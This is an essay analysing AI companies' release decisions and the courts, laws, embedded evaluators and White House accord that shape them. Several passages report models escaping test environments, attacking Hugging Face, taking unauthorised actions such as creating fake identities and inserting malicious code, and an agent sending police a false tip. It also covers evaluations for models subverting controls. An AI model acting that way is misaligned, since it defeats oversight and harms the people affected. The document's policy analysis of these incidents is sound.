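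Government pressure doesn't explain the April decision well, because Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon was about the company allowing too little military use of its models. Anthropic's restraint evidently did not spare it regulatory scrutiny. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that Mythos's abilities had prompted this scrutiny and that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on the model in September.

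### Windows Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main selling point of its new Copilot+ PCs. The feature takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and lets the user search everything that has appeared there. Microsoft planned to ship it on 18 June. It had not first tested Recall with Windows Insiders, the volunteers who normally try new features before release, even though Recall could record passwords, medical letters and private messages.

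Security researchers got a test version running within days. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found that Recall stored the text from its pictures in an ordinary database that other software on the computer could read. Alexander Hagenah published a program, TotalRecall, that extracted this text. An attacker who got malware onto a PC could therefore have quickly copied a record of months of someone's activity.

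Microsoft gave way in two steps. On 7 June Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, announced that Recall would be off unless users turned it on, and that they would have to prove their identity to open it. On 13 June Microsoft removed it from the launch. It then moved the sensitive processing into a protected part of the computer's memory, added a filter for details such as card numbers, and let users uninstall the feature. Microsoft gave Insiders a preview in November and released Recall generally on 25 April 2025, ten months late.

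The redesign made Recall considerably safer, but in May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows version by default, because Microsoft had given app developers no better way to keep private messages out of Recall. Recall remains optional, and Windows Central reported in early 2026 that Microsoft was reconsidering the feature's future.

The dispute over Recall was clearly about safety, but Microsoft's internal review deserves little of the credit for holding it back. Outsiders found the faults in the original design after the company had announced it with a launch date. Government pressure probably helped too. In April 2024, a US government board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate after Chinese hackers broke into officials' email. The next month, Satya Nadella told staff to put security ahead of other priorities, including new features. Brad Smith,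 Microsoft's president, testified to Congress about the hack on 13 June, the day Microsoft pulled Recall from the launch.

Microsoft could also afford the delay, because its partners could sell the new computers without Recall and nobody was paying a separate subscription for it. Copilot in Microsoft 365 would have been much harder to remove.

### Apple's Siri and its news summaries

In June 2024, Apple announced a more personal Siri that would understand what was on the screen, draw on a user's messages and emails, and carry out actions inside apps. Apple advertised these abilities with the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025 it postponed them, saying they would take longer than it had thought, and withdrew a television advertisement that showed them.

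Poor quality is the best-supported explanation for why Apple held back the Siri features. Bloomberg reported that Robby Walker, then a senior Siri manager, told his staff the features worked properly only two thirds to 80 percent of the time. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, later said the first design could not reach the reliability Apple wanted, so the company had switched to another.

Safety concerns may have contributed to the delay. The programmer Simon Willison guessed at the time that Apple was worried about prompt injection, since an assistant that reads private messages and acts inside apps is an obvious target for hidden instructions. Apple has not confirmed this, and it would have had to wait anyway at the failure rates Walker described.

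Much of Apple's legal exposure came from delaying the more personalised Siri, so it does not explain the delay. Customers sued Apple in March 2025 for advertising features that did not exist. A company that announces a product early to keep up with its rivals can face legal claims even if it never ships anything unsafe. The commercial damage was otherwise modest, and iPhone revenue rose by about 4 percent in the financial year to September 2025. When Apple agreed in January 2026 to use Google's Gemini, the two companies again promised a more personalised Siri, this time for later that year.

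Apple released an iPhone feature that combined several news notifications into one summary, which appeared under the news organisation's name or logo. In December 2024 a summary of BBC notifications included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained. Other summaries included false reports that Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested and that a player had won a darts final that had not yet taken place.

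Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly. On 16 January 2025, about a month after the BBC's complaint, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and it released the change to the public later that month. It brought them back in September 2025, but made them optional and warned that a summary might change a headline's meaning.

The errors were harmful, particularly the false report about a named person, but Apple seems to have suspended the summaries mainly because of publishers' complaints and the risk to its reputation. It had known from the start that language models make such mistakes. The suspension probably also cost Apple much less than withdrawing AI Overviews would have cost Google, since few people would switch phones because theirs stopped summarising the news.

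### ChatGPT's adult mode

Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults from that December. OpenAI missed that date and shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) gives several reasons. The age-checking system made too many errors, employees objected, and advisers warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach". OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over deaths and wanted to focus on business customers and programming tools.

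All the rival explanations apply here, and the evidence gives little basis for judging how much each one mattered. The safety advisers were certainly more likely to succeed because the product no longer fitted OpenAI's strategy. Meta's safety staff had no such advantage, and teenagers lost access to its chatbot characters only after press reports and a lawsuit.

### Keeping a model inside the company

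A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

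OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company disputed that the employees are worried. The report does not establish how many employees share that worry, though, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist.

Anthropic is right about the risk of internal use. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. In August Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape from test environments, and that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Refusing to sell a model prevents customers from misusing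 it, but doesn't limit what the model might do with the company's own computers and internet connection.

A developer can also benefit from a model it never sells by using it to write code and help with research, which may help it build the next model sooner. A company therefore gives up less than it appears to when it withholds a model from the public, and could even widen its lead. It would give up more by stopping training or internal use, so OpenAI's two-week pause is a somewhat stronger sign of caution than its decision not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra.

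## Can courts, laws and outside assessors change the incentives?

A company that voluntarily holds back a model can still release it a month later. A court or regulator can make a careless launch expensive or illegal, and an outside assessor can make the carelessness public. In the payoff model of two rivals, the threat of these penalties lowers the payoff from shipping early. But it changes a release decision only if executives expect the penalty to be imposed and to be large relative to the revenue.

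### The judgments against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. In 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta*. The penalty was $375 million, based on the maximum of $5,000 per violation. Judge Bryan Biedscheid also ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large. In August 2026, he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

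Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. The state therefore sued Meta over its own conduct in designing its products and in describing their safety to the public. The judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence.

The ruling also requires Meta, for five years, to limit the time that under-18s in New Mexico spend on its platforms, stop sending them notifications overnight, hide their like counts by default and report publicly to the court twice a year. The judge did not order the strictest form of age verification and left that choice to the legislature.

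Almost all of this concerns social media, except for the court's order that Meta prevent romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. But the state's argument should work at least as well against chatbots, because a company can hardly blame its users for sentences its own model generated. Companies can still argue that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, or that nobody can prove the chatbot caused a particular death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat the output of the companion-chatbot company Character.AI as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court decided the question.

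Less than three weeks after the New Mexico ruling, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that the agreement ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and settled claims by 47 states.

New Mexico then won a separate privacy case against Meta over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026) reported that jurors found 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders misleading. They counted more than 43 million violations, based on how many people each statement had reached. The judge found that state law justified a penalty of more than $219 billion but reduced it to $25 billion. Meta says it will appeal.

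Meta made a net profit of about $60 billion in 2025, which gives a sense of scale:

| Case | Amount | Share of Meta's 2025 profit | Time Meta needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, harm to children | $0.94 billion | 1.6% | 6 days |
| Settlement with the states | $17.1 billion | 28% | 3.4 months |
| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion | 41% | 5 months |

On its own, the first judgment is too small to deter a company of Meta's size, but it let Meta estimate what losing everywhere might cost. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so $942 million is roughly $450 per resident. At that rate, losing nationwide would cost Meta about $150 billion. The settlement is only about $50 per American. By settling, the states gave up the chance of a much larger sum but avoided years of appeals and a real risk of losing.

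Investors do not seem to expect even the largest penalty to hurt Meta for long. The analyst Gil Luria told The Straits Times that the penalty was costly but unlikely to affect the value of a company worth nearly $2 trillion. He expected Meta to keep appealing and drag the cases out.

The main weakness of lawsuits is that they are slow. By the time the judge ruled, Meta had already stopped teenagers from using its chatbot characters, probably in part because it had to hand over internal messages before the trial. This pressure could weaken if companies respond by telling staff to put fewer objections in writing.

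The privacy case could matter a lot for responsible-AI promises because it shows that a company can owe billions for misleading reassurances. California's suit against OpenAI also concerns safety claims, and the ACCC's case against Microsoft concerns what the company told subscribers. A company that fears such cases can either do what it said it would or say less. Meta's lawyers call the New Mexico case a "tax on speech". The description is self-serving, but they are right that counting violations by audience size makes any public statement riskier for a company with billions of users.

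### The case for strict liability

Most claims over a harmful product are easier to win if the victim can show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for harm its AI caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone the animal hurts. The idea gained support in the autumn of 2026 after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. In one, an Anthropic research agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

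Suppose a safety fix costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm. If victims can prove carelessness for only a fifth of that harm, the company expects to pay $6 million and saves money by skipping the fix. Under strict liability, victims need to prove only that the product caused the harm. If they can prove that for half of the harm, the company expects to pay $15 million and has a reason to make the fix.

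The rule would help less where the cause of the harm is disputed. If victims in the same example could trace only a quarter of the harm to the product, the company would expect to pay $7.5 million and would still skip the fix. In the suits over suicides, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT did not cause the deaths, and the families would still have to answer that argument under strict liability. A claim is also worth little against a company that cannot pay. Character.AI, which families had sued over harm to teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

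Kahn lists other drawbacks. Strict liability might curtail open-source AI, presumably because a developer that publishes a model cannot control what strangers do with it. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a law firm's misuse of its model may decide to offer legal services itself so that it can supervise the work.

The case for strict liability seems fairly good for everyday assistants, because large companies can pay claims, buy insurance and spread the cost over many users. It is weaker for catastrophes, since no company could compensate the victims of a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

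### Which promises have become law?

Several promises in the Biden-Harris Administration's July 2023 *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* are now legal duties under the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The European duties in the table apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group. The main Californian duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

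| Promise in 2023 | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Developers must evaluate models, including by adversarial testing | Developers must follow their own published framework and summarise their risk assessments |
| Use independent experts | The code of practice expects it in many cases | Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Protect model weights | Developers must provide adequate security | The framework must explain how the developer secures them |
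| Report abilities and limits | Developers must document them for regulators and business customers | Developers must publish a report by the day of deployment |
| Share information about risks | Developers must report serious incidents | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The European law has more force. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3 percent would be about $6 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which affects a release decision far more directly than a fine does.

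In July 2026 the EU postponed another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The duties for frontier models remain in place. The delay mostly affects companies that build or use AI for sensitive decisions, including businesses that adapt a general assistant to screen job applicants.

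Under SB 53, California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which Meta earns in less than ten minutes. The law probably has more effect by making it illegal for a developer to ignore its own published framework. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. Developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so the law also applies to models that are never sold.

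But each developer still writes its own framework and can legally loosen it by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from weakening its pause pledge. The law might encourage vaguer promises, because a precise one is easier to break. Developers can also benefit from ambiguity in the rules they write. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it was confident it had complied.

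Neither the Commission nor California appears to have announced a fine under these provisions. The lack of European fines is weak evidence about the law's effect, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. So far, the laws have mainly changed what companies write and publish. OpenAI, for instance, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework largely to comply with them.

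Both sets of frontier rules also leave out most of the harm that ordinary assistants do. SB 243, a separate California law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. People who are harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. One such payment is trivial for a large company, but a violation that affects a million users could become very expensive.

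### Assessors inside the companies

Regulators and courts usually learn about a problem after the launch. Outside testers used to have little more time to act, because companies often gave them a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Assessors also learn little from a late test about how a company monitors its own use of a model. Apollo sells expertise in this kind of work and stands to gain from the change it recommends, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument.

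Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

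The first big test of these terms came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessors could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

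This is a legitimate reason, and it also suits Anthropic commercially. METR had kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

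METR also disagreed with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An employee who reached that conclusion could have raised it internally, but Anthropic might never have told the public.

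OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A short delay can be sensible if a report describes a security flaw that OpenAI hasn't fixed yet. Delaying a critical report until after a launch would be much harder to defend.

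The assignments are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

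Sam Altman had pledged "employee level" access, but the pilot looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) dated the pledge to 12 September and concluded that the pilots did not meet it, though he welcomed them and thought the four assessors were good choices.

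By early December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was also complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave the team unable to tell whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo could say so because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. If the pilot ends without a firm finding, that right should make it harder for OpenAI to present the result as evidence that its models are safe.

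None of these assessors can stop a launch. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, but those supervisors have legal powers and the banks cannot remove them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

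Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic. That disagreement counts somewhat against the charge that METR is too close to be critical, but it does not answer the point about authority. METR's harshest finding so far concerned a threshold, on models whose risk it agreed was low, so nobody has yet seen how the arrangement would work if METR found a valuable model too dangerous to use.

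Assessors can still influence a release when the fix is cheap. SecureBio's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to correct the model before launch. Companies have good reason to accept such warnings, because they would rather learn of a flaw from an assessor than through a customer complaint or a lawsuit.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the Trump administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

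- The company monitors what its frontier models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The structure resembles the one that banks and listed companies use for financial controls. Its most useful feature may be that the auditor reports directly to directors, because product leaders would find it harder to soften a bad report before directors see it. But none of the four layers requires the auditor's approval before a release.

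The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after meeting with the signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a board committee meeting.

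The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. That could work well if the auditors help to make the standards stricter. But each company chooses its auditor and writes the standards, whereas a financial auditor checks accounts against rules someone else set. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The December deadline may require little new work from two of the signatories. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, probably have more to do. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are not signatories.

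The accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord mentions possible future laws, and Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

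The companies still have reason to take the White House seriously. In June the administration used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, a step that the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called unprecedented. In October it ordered frontier developers to disclose any incidents in which AI agents acted without permission. Kahn described this as the closest the administration had come to mandating anything, but added that it had strongly hinted at restrictions on releases when making its earlier voluntary requests.

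Such pressure can work faster than any court, but companies cannot easily predict it. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. A company that does not know the rules may put more effort into staying on good terms with officials than into making its models safer.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

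A joint pause would be an agreement between competitors to hold back products, and competition law usually forbids such agreements. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies can discuss safety. Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will need more than similar speeches to win. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone does not establish an agreement. The companies also kept releasing models that autumn, which makes a secret pact to slow down harder to believe.

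The antitrust claim would become much stronger if the companies agreed to a joint pause, as some of their leaders have proposed. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on a professional engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence, holding that competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. An AI company that defended a joint pause by citing the dangers of a race would be making a fairly similar argument.

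Some kinds of cooperation carry more legal risk than others. Companies that share a test for dangerous cyber abilities, or warn each other about a security flaw, can still each decide when to launch. An agreement to release nothing before June would restrict what customers can buy, and subscribers could claim three times their losses. The risk from the accord's regular meetings on safety standards falls between these cases and depends on whether the companies discuss how to test models or when to release them. The government's blessing makes a federal prosecution less likely but does not by itself prevent a private lawsuit.

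In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal safety exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A few dominant companies could use a broad exemption to keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals. Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to correct, though it would not bind a judge in a private case.

A law that required every developer to meet the same standard before training or release would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. Each company can also slow down on its own without breaking competition law. The legal risk is therefore a fair reason for executives to avoid a private pact, but it does not explain why a company would ship a product its own reviewers considered unsafe.
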